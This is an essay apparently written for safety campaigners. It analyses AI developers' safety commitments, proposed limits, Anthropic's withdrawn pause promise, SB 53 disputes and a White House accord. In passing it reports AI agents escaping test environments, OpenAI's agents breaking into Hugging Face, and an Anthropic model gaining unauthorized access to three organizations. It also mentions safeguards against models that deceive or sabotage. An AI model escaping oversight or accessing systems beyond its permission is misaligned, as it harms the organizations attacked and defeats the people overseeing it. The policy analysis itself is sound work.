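Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A score of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

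A single number like perplexity is attractive for a binding limit because it leaves less room for argument than a risk estimate. But to compare companies fairly, regulators would have to test their models on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text secret so that no model was trained on it. Perplexity also doesn't show whether people can still monitor a model, so OpenAI's first threshold would need a second test.

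In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right that it sets no limits an auditor could enforce today. But OpenAI accepted the principle that a developer should have to prove its safeguards before going further, and campaigners can use that as a precedent.

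Amodei wants something similar in addition to the speed limit. His principles, as listed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, include capability thresholds that would block the training or deployment of models without matching gains in safety and security. He also wants government testers or licensed third parties to be able to block both releases and internal training. So the two companies largely agree on the form of a binding threshold, but neither has said where it should be.

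Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may still use the model for safety and security work. Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that this is hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop, the waits would total 84 days.

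On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would gain 12 to 18 months and the nine-month rule 54 months. All these figures are too high, because older models and human researchers would keep working during each wait, and the companies could overlap some of the waits with other tasks. Häggström knows this and chose assumptions that favor Amodei. The comparison still shows how much the length of each wait matters. The law Amodei wants might make a real difference, but Anthropic's current rule probably won't gain much time and is mainly useful for showing that a company can work this way.

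Amodei supports a version of the AI Futures Project's third option, but he is not proposing a limits-first ladder. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he would presumably reject the project's first step.

### Would early limits let China win?

The usual objection is that American limits would let China take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that US models are four to eight months ahead. It thinks China would need longer than that, about a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. They train their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and would have less to copy if there were no new American models.

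The group also thinks racing may not preserve the lead. American companies can't yet protect their models from a foreign intelligence service, so China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American company built one. Slowing down while improving security might leave the US further ahead when it matters most. China might adopt similar limits because it also wants AI to be safe. If it didn't, and was about to take the lead, the US could speed up again.

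The security argument is the strongest of these, but it works only if the companies use the time to improve security. A recent delay at Anthropic is some evidence that they might. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which helped it move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Six weeks is a substantial delay when the whole lead is four to eight months.

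The plan to speed up again is less convincing. Washington would have to notice in time that China was catching up, and companies would need to restart quickly. From the first day, companies would also lobby for the restart, and they could always cite some Chinese release as a reason.

Even if all this went well, the group thinks that domestic limits could provide only about a year of extra time. An early pause would use up part of that year while models were still relatively weak, unless it also improved security or slowed China. Campaigners who put limits first therefore need to consider when a limit starts as well as whether it passes. The group is confident that aggressive limits would be right at about the Automated Coder milestone, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting now would be clearly good, while others think it would be neutral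 or only slightly good.

Waiting has its own danger. By the time everyone agrees that AI has reached the milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones.

China may be a weaker political obstacle than it was. Leicht thinks Congress and the executive branch could soon be willing to constrain AI without a deal with Beijing. Amodei argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways. Mowshowitz agrees and supports the three bills Amodei names for this purpose.

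### Can the government be trusted with a blunt limit?

A government could run these rules badly or use them against a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project replies that the crude rules are safer in this respect. Everyone would have to meet the same percentage, and an official who let a friendly company cheat would be ignoring a clear violation. With risk scores, an assessor's bias would be hard to prove. This favors starting with crude rules, but it also makes the last step of the ladder the most dangerous under a hostile government, so a country could sensibly stop at the shares or the age limit.

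The same percentage wouldn't affect all companies equally. A company with many paying customers could easily fill a 70% inference share, while one with good researchers and few customers would have to leave computers idle or sell their use cheaply. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg suggested Meta might move computing power from research to inference, and that cynics might say Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. A government could favor one company by its choice of percentage.

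Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calling Amodei's plan regulatory capture. But like Anthropic's June proposal, the plan would spare small companies, and limits on research would hurt the largest developers most.

A more serious problem is that progress could jump when a pause ends, because companies keep buying chips and people keep having ideas during it. The AI Futures Project worries about this mainly for long international agreements, and thinks it matters less for a domestic limit that lasts about a year. Moving from a pause to minimum shares would let companies put the accumulated chips and ideas to use gradually, but only if the shares were ready when the pause ended. If Congress imposed a pause and then failed to agree on a replacement, the likely outcomes would be a sudden restart or a pause much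 longer than planned.

### Winning a government's measure from a company

The AI Futures Project wrote its options for the federal government, but it thinks state enforcement or an agreement among companies might be enough for some of them. The pause is the least suitable for a corporate campaign, because it would cost a company the most and a joint promise to stop would raise the antitrust problems described earlier.

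The age limit is more promising because Anthropic has already adopted a small version. Campaigners don't need to persuade the company that such a rule is possible, and they can quote its chief executive in favor of a longer wait. Suppose a developer loses 3 units for each week it waits, almost entirely from falling behind rivals. A campaign that can impose a loss of 12 units could win a four-week wait, twice Anthropic's current one, but not a 60-day wait, over which the developer would lose about 26 units. If the main rivals adopted the same wait and the loss fell to 1 unit a week, the developer would lose less than 9 units over 60 days and would accept.

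The best demand may therefore be a wait of about four weeks now and a 60-day wait once named rivals agree to match it. Häggström reports that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check the shorter wait immediately if their access covers how its researchers use new models.

Conceding may cost companies less than they fear. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its delays, which it announced amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. But the shares had fallen below their listing price the week before, and a single day's rise doesn't show that investors would tolerate a much longer delay. The criticism may have contributed to the delays, although Amodei says that Anthropic acted proactively.

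Campaigners could also ask each company to use 5% of its computing power for published safety research. The group recommends a pilot of 5% to 20%, and everyone on its team supports trying moderate limits right away. The pilot would show whether publication keeps capabilities research out of the safety share, which nobody knows yet. It would also establish how auditors measure a company's computing power, which they would need for larger shares.

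A voluntary rule would not bind any company that refused it. The leading developers signed an accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves, but two months later there was still no new law or real enforcement. Amodei himself wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A campaign that won a wait or a safety share from one or two developers would give legislators a tested rule to copy, but legislators would still have to apply it to the rest.

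## What happens when a company breaks or withdraws a commitment?

A voluntary commitment gives campaigners leverage over a company only if dropping it would hurt the company. Since 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each faced complaints that they broke or abandoned a written safety promise. The wording of the promise mattered a good deal in these cases, but the company's power to change that wording probably mattered more.

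### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying that model". They also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" took part. The commitments set no deadline for publishing a model's assessment, and no government could enforce them.

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without publishing any information about safety tests. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives a timeline of what followed. On 3 April, a Google manager explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental". On 16 April, Google published a model card, a short report on the model and its tests, which didn't mention outside testers. On 28 April, Google added that "third party external testers" had taken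 part, but did not name them.

Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the six-page card "meager".

PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June. In August it published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Google replied that it was keeping its Seoul commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

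The part about the institute was new. In April, when *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) covered the missing document, Google avoided direct questions about the institute's role. So the campaign may have got Google to disclose one fact, five months after the release, though Google might have disclosed it anyway. The delay did the company little harm besides embarrassment.

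PauseAI said Google had violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks first, since Google could have run its tests on time and published the results late. But it called Google's silence about governments an explicit violation, because Google had promised an explanation and hadn't given one.

The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name every outside tester. Those changes would have closed the gaps that Google had used, but a company could still have decided that the promise didn't cover a particular model. OpenAI did this that year when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

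### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a much more definite promise in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards they required. The original 2023 version, quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required "ASL-3" security, a stricter level of protection against theft, for models that reached a certain level of capability. If a new model reached that level during training before the security was ready, Anthropic committed to "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

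But the policy also let Anthropic weaken its commitments. The 2023 version let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". By 2025, a footnote said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. The board could also rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, but did not need the trust's consent.

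On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to delay development of its most capable models if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if every competitor with a similar model can make a strong case that its risks are contained. In the first case, the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, but says that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

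Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.
- The political climate in the US had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

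The new policy adds that if a careful developer paused by itself, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic made the change before it had to pause, so strictly speaking it withdrew the promise rather than breaking it. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders saw no real difference, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

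Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought an honest policy better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argued that a strict promise to pause when a model crosses a threshold gives a company a reason not to admit that one has. But they faulted Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

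The change gave campaigners a grievance. Announcing the March protest in San Francisco in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi (2026) said it came after Anthropic had removed its commitment. Anthropic did not restore the commitment. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought fit, and credited this change to readers' comments (Anthropic, 2026). In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy doesn't cover. This wording is friendlier, but nobody could show that the company had failed to strongly consider a pause.

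Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, and that the company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. Anthropic kept the promise while it was affordable and withdrew it when the next safety levels looked very expensive, which fits Johnston's rule for when companies concede.

Anthropic made small changes even to the commitments that were easier to keep. In the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. In 2024 it had reported finishing a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit, and then extended the limit to six months. It gave a reason each time, and the longer interval may well have produced better tests. But because Anthropic could change the deadline itself, the deadline helped outsiders only by letting them see that it had been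 missed.

### OpenAI and the first dispute under SB 53

California's SB 53 is supposed to solve part of this problem by making it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework. The first public accusation of a violation came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was its first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

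Johnston's group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in the model. But it admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

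Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". Nathan Calvin of Encode said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no court or regulator has publicly ruled on the allegation.

The law made the dispute more serious. In 2025 Google could treat its critics as a public relations problem, while OpenAI had to defend its compliance with a statute that carries fines. But OpenAI wrote its own framework, and uncertainty about what it means has so far worked in OpenAI's favor. Other developers' lawyers have presumably noticed that a vague framework is easier to defend than a precise one.

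Anthropic's 2026 policy says that it deals with statutes such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. Campaigners could therefore win an ambitious promise in a company's best-known policy and find that the legal duty applies to a separate, more modest document. Anyone seeking a new commitment has reason to ask which document it will go into.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted SB 53 to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which is a more likely reason for the change of position than the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

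### California's suit against OpenAI

California brought its first big case under older laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The cover of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and on nuisance (harm to the public's health, safety or property), but not SB 53.

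California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public". According to the state, OpenAI assured people that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Attorney General Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. No court has ruled on the allegations.

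If the state wins on this point, campaigners will have a new kind of leverage, because a company can't change what it told the public before an accident. OpenAI's assurances about its testing were not a commitment in a framework, so the company could not withdraw them by amending a document.

Bonta also had a commitment from OpenAI that the company could not change on its own. In 2025 OpenAI needed his office's clearance to restructure as a for-profit company. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which draws on Politico, he obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. No campaign described so far has won terms like these. The state won these terms because OpenAI wanted something that only officials could grant, so campaigners might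 benefit from watching for mergers, stock listings and government contracts.

Private citizens have a harder time enforcing commitments. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a plaintiff in Hawaii describes asking a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company takes safety measures it has called necessary. One is giving 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research, as it had earlier pledged. The specific figure makes this pledge easier to check than most, but the pledge gave members of the public no clear right to enforce it.

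### The European inquiries

The European Commission could formally request information instead of relying on a company's promise. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had sent such requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. They concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorized access to three other organizations. The two companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office judged them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

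British lawmakers had asked Google about external evaluation a year earlier, and the company responded only with one sentence to a magazine. The AI Office's questions are much harder to avoid because it can fine a company under the AI Act.

The inquiry has produced no findings, and it may fail because the AI Act might not cover what happened. The agents escaped during tests of models, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such testing. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could open formal cases in December, though *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, says the decision may slip into January.

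### When leaders' warnings become evidence

On 12 November, four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. They rely partly on the same unfair competition law. Their complaint cites cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own statements that AI might someday destroy humanity, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). Amodei, for instance, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. The companies did not immediately comment.

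A court order halting five of the world's largest AI developers would be extraordinary, and the plaintiffs will probably not get one. But if the case lasts long enough for them to demand internal documents, it could produce information that campaigners can use elsewhere.

The suit could also discourage executives from speaking about the danger of AI, because a leader who warns that it might kill everyone and then keeps building it helps prove that the company knew. So far it has not silenced Amodei or Altman. Eighteen days after the suit, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals for limits on AI, and OpenAI did so while also defending itself against California. Both leaders' earlier warnings are already on the record, so they would gain little by going quiet now. A company that sells shares to the public also has to tell investors about serious risks.

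A company is easier to sue over a specific promise than over a warning, because the promise gives a plaintiff a specific breach to prove. A call for government action commits the company to nothing. Both of the November proposals mainly ask governments to act, but that may only reflect the companies' view that voluntary limits don't work. Anthropic was already writing "expect" instead of "commit" in June, before any of these suits. A few weeks of evidence can't show whether the suits influenced the proposals.

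Legislators could reduce the risk. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, because that would discourage repairs. A similar rule could protect a company that publishes a warning or adopts a voluntary safeguard, while leaving it liable for false reassurances like those California alleges.

### Making a promise harder to drop

A company that no longer wants to keep a promise can break it or openly withdraw it, and it will tend to choose whichever costs less. The hold that a promise gives campaigners is therefore roughly

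the smaller of *d* × *e* × *L* and *W*

where *d* is the chance that outsiders can show a breach, *e* is the chance that someone then acts on it, *L* is what the company would lose if they did, and *W* is the cost of withdrawing the promise.

Suppose *d* is 50%, *e* is 40% and *L* is 40 units. The company then loses 8 units on average by breaking the promise. But if it can withdraw the promise and lose only 3, campaigners can threaten it with a loss of only 3. Better evidence or larger fines won't increase that loss, so campaigners would have to make withdrawal more damaging to the company.

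Naming a specific act and a deadline raises *d*. An outside enforcer raises *e* and usually *L*. Limits on the company's power to amend the text raise *W*, and the voluntary promises lacked these limits most.

| Commitment | Deadline | Named act | Outside enforcer | Who can change the text | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Seoul commitments | None for a model's report | Explain outsiders' role in assessments | None | Not Google alone, but it interprets the text | Google named one outside tester after five months |
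| Anthropic's promise to pause | None, but a capability level triggered it | Pause training | None | Anthropic's board | Anthropic withdrew it |
| OpenAI's framework under SB 53 | Before release | Add safeguards, on disputed conditions | California's attorney general | OpenAI, if it publishes the change | An allegation, with no public ruling |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Applies to each model | Have a committee review its safety | California's attorney general | Not OpenAI alone | No public ruling on a breach |
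| EU AI Act duties | In force since August 2025 | Test models and reduce systemic risks | European Commission | EU legislators | Information requests, with formal cases possible |

In the table, officials with legal powers got further than petitioners, but none of the legal cases has reached a ruling, so the table can't show that enforceable commitments work. Anthropic's promise was the clearest of the five and the only one that disappeared completely, so clear wording is not enough if the company can replace the text.

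A better version of the Seoul promise might read: "Within 14 days of letting the public use any new model, under any label, we will publish its safety tests and name every outside tester." This wording would cover previews without any debate over whether they counted as deployments. Campaigners could also ask the company to give six months' notice of any change that weakens the promise, while allowing it to strengthen the promise immediately.

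Current practice has moved away from advance notice. Anthropic's 2025 policy promised to publish changes before they took effect, while the 2026 version allows it to publish them the same day. SB 53 allows a developer to publish a change up to 30 days after making it. Under either rule, campaigners may have no chance to object before a commitment is withdrawn.

A promise that is hard to withdraw is also harder to win, since a company that can't predict its rivals will want a way out. Amendment rules suit less demanding commitments, such as publication and access for evaluators, because a hold of 8 is too weak to sustain a pause that loses a company 60 units. Anthropic might accept a modest amendment rule. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports, but the board still only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.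 Campaigners could ask that the trust also have to approve any change that weakens the policy.

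## Which demands are most easily met in name only?

Breaking or withdrawing a promise usually draws some criticism. A company can avoid this by accepting a demand and relabeling its existing practices as compliance, which lets it get credit for a concession while changing little.

Compliance in name only can hurt a ladder more than a refusal. In the first section's example, a published framework satisfied enough supporters that the campaign's pressure fell from 12 units to 8, short of the 10 needed to make the developer admit evaluators. A framework with real thresholds and test results gives journalists and legislators something to use. If that adds 4 units of pressure, the total returns to 12 and the developer admits the evaluators. A framework that describes the company's existing habits in general terms satisfies the same supporters but gives journalists and legislators nothing to use,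 so the pressure stays at 8 and the developer refuses. The campaign would have done better to skip the framework and ask for evaluators while it still had all 12 units.

Writing down existing practice can be useful, because once a company has published a precise account of what it does, outsiders can notice if it stops. This is most of what California's SB 53 achieves. But the demand is met in name only if the text is so loose that the company could stop the practice and still comply.

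### Promising to strive and promising to meet a standard

Johnston used the food industry in 2023 to illustrate the difference between vague and concrete promises. Food companies will happily promise to "strive to make sure our animals can lead happy and healthy lives", but they are much more reluctant to promise "We will meet the UEP certified cage-free guidelines", because a concrete commitment exposes them to liability. An inspector can check a barn against the guidelines, but the first promise sets no standard to check.

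UEP stands for United Egg Producers, the American egg industry's own trade group, so a named standard can be weak. But campaigners can still tell when a company misses a weak standard, and they can push to tighten it.

Johnston worried that AI companies would mostly offer the vaguer kind of promise, citing the voluntary commitments that seven of them had just made with the White House. The Batch's *ChatGPT Performance Drifts, Apple Grapples With Generative AI* also called most of the points so vague that everyone could "declare success without doing much that they don't already do". Tech Policy Press welcomed the commitments but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* was more hopeful and strongly supported them, partly as a possible step toward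 binding rules.

That hope came true for a while. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, though it's unclear how much the 2023 commitments had to do with it. President Trump revoked the order about fifteen months later, on the first day of his second term, which he could do without asking Congress. In June 2026, PPC Land reported, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release.

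Companies still sign promises to strive toward goals. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the ten principles are supposed to create "a human-centred approach to the development and application" of AI. A company could probably describe almost any product launch as human-centered.

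### Grading the Seoul frameworks

The sixteen companies that promised safety frameworks at Seoul had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to deliver them. On the summit's opening day, Johnston published an online report card that graded each policy on the quality of its written commitments and, where there was evidence, on whether the company had carried them out. Johnston warned readers not to take the grades too seriously because they were "one opinionated take".

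The overall verdict was poor. Johnston found both compliance and quality "much worse than I would have hoped".

Johnston measured the policies against two common reasons for wanting them. One is that they encourage a race to the top, in which companies compete on safety to attract staff and public trust, but Johnston saw little urgency or rigor to suggest such a race. The other is that voluntary policies let companies try out different practices so that legislators can later adopt the best. But Johnston thought the policies differed mostly in "how vague they can be while claiming to manage risks", so legislators can't learn much from comparing them.

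That criticism is probably too harsh on the most detailed frameworks, which supplied concepts for later laws. It is fair for the thin ones, whose publishers could claim to have kept the same Seoul promise as a company that had done far more work. A public grade removes some of that unearned credit and costs very little to produce. Johnston hoped the report card would show outsiders that some frameworks deserve more trust than others.

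By 2026 critics were also objecting to the better frameworks, on different grounds. In May, Fortune (2026) carried an argument that Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks were serious efforts but were both limited by being internal, with each company setting its own thresholds and deciding how much to reveal. More precise wording won't fix this if the company can still choose an easy threshold.

### The White House accord

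The most prominent recent test is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Brockman for OpenAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the summit but did not sign.

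Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's text, in which companies that train and deploy frontier models promise "four layers of controls and audits". Each layer resembles an existing demand without its most burdensome part.

| Layer | What the companies promised | A stronger demand already in circulation | What is missing |
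|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems | Publish a safety framework and follow it, as California requires | Publication, and thresholds that trigger action |
| Internal checks | Have an internal team confirm that the controls work and problems get fixed | Give embedded evaluators this job, as Amodei proposed that month | Anyone from outside the company |
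| Outside audits | Have an external auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Let someone else assign the evaluators, and let them publish | Rules on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor sees and who reads the results |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | Let the government block a dangerous model, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have done | Any outside power to stop a release |

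The accord offers less on publication than OpenAI, one of its signatories, had already requested. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June that OpenAI wanted a federal law to codify recent and pending state laws, which make developers publish their frameworks. None of the accord's four layers slows AI development, although the summit followed calls from Amodei and Altman to slow it. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

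The promise of outside audits may be the easiest for campaigners to mistake for a victory. Johnston (2023) pointed out that before a company can commit to external auditing, someone has to settle what the audits are, who conducts them and which models they cover. The accord leaves all of this open. A company could satisfy it by shopping around for a friendly consultant who reads its documents for a week. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects more broadly that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

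Some signatories had little to change. Anthropic had named Accenture as an embedded evaluator before the summit. OpenAI had agreed with California in 2025 to have a committee review the safety of each model, so it could probably cite that as a first step toward board oversight.

### Dates, penalties and the power to stop

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

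The September text had no deadlines, but on 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force. By the end of 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to hold" a meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, adds that a company faces no penalty for missing a date.

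Dates are still an improvement, because anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But the deadlines apply mostly to preparations. A roadmap only commits a company to making later commitments, and a company that only has to aim to hold a meeting can comply without holding one. The order is also odd, because an auditor could be in place a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit, and the company will write those standards itself.

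Anthropic already has two evaluators, and OpenAI signed agreements with four in November, so the hiring deadline requires little of either company. It may change more at Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX.

Nobody outside a company gains the power to stop a release. The board committee could presumably stop one, since it must ensure that problems get fixed, but directors already had that power. Kanchwala reports that Trump suggested a committee to oversee the whole industry, without making clear who would sit on it or whether its decisions would be binding.

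The government may have more influence in practice than the accord gives it. Hashim and colleagues described the administration's approach in December as approval before release in all but name. But if a company delays a model because it fears the White House, the accord isn't the reason, and campaigners couldn't use it to insist on a delay if officials lost interest.

### Does the accord help or displace stronger rules?

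The accord is arguably real progress. Six rivals accepted the same four layers on the same day, which reduces the competitive disadvantage of adopting each one. The layers apply during training as well as after release. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models got out of testing environments, and rules that apply only at release would have come too late to prevent those.

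The new teams and committees may also outlast the enthusiasm that led to them. Johnston has argued that large bureaucracies find it much easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them, and that a company that abandons a public safety commitment may face claims that it misled customers or investors. A board committee adds to that legal risk, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning would struggle to convince a court that they didn't know about the problem.

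The accord could also become law. Its signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the administration is considering doing so. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

The case against the accord is that politicians will treat a first step as sufficient. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that the accord formalizes self-regulation as Washington's answer to the worst run of AI safety failures so far. Basu contrasts Amodei's caution with the reaction of David Sacks, who said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, also took the accord to mean that the US would stick with self-regulation.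 Asked why the rules shouldn't be tougher, Trump said the chief executives "love" America.

A rough calculation shows how little displacement it would take to outweigh the benefits. Say that a binding law would be worth 10 units of safety and the accord 1 unit, which counts only if no law passes. If the chance of a law would have been 50% without the accord, the expected value was 5. With the accord, and a chance *q* of a law, it is

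10*q* + 1(1 − *q*)

which falls below 5 once *q* drops below 44%. So the accord does net harm if it reduces the chance of a law by more than about six percentage points. If the audits turn out to be rigorous and the accord is worth 3 units, the chance could drop by 21 points before it did net harm. People who disagree about the accord may therefore mostly be disagreeing about how good the audits will be.

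So far there is little sign that the accord is displacing legislation in Congress, where all three serious proposals in early December would let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept asking for government limits after they signed. But none of those proposals is law, and the greater risk is that Trump could cite the accord as a reason to veto any that reaches him.

Campaigners can support the accord conditionally. In June, AI executives offered G7 leaders a common framework for setting standards, in which companies and governments would share some of the oversight. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting the offer only if government and civil society joined the process and the results were enforceable.

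The same approach would suit the accord. Before the January deadline, campaigners could ask each company to publish its minimum standards, disclose its auditor's terms of access, and set a date for the auditor's first public report. These are small requests, so a company that refused them would make it obvious that it had committed to little when it agreed to an audit.

### Wording that is harder to satisfy cheaply

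A company can fake a step more easily when outsiders can see less of it. Even a framework with little substance is public, which is why Johnston could grade it.

A demand for more safety spending is probably the easiest to meet in name only, because outsiders usually see only a total. For example, a developer might spend $10 billion a year on research, $300 million of it on safety. If asked to raise safety's share to 10%, it could reclassify as safety $700 million of existing work on following instructions, filtering spam and protecting customers' data. An auditor would find it hard to object, because safety and capabilities research overlap so much.

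Outside testing is almost as easy to meet in name only, since the public may learn nothing beyond the tester's name. Embedded evaluators are harder to fake because they will notice if the company keeps them away from anything important, but this helps only if their contract lets them say so. A company could call an ordinary gap between two training runs a pause. The simplest way to get around a demand for a threshold is to set it well above anything the next model is likely to reach.

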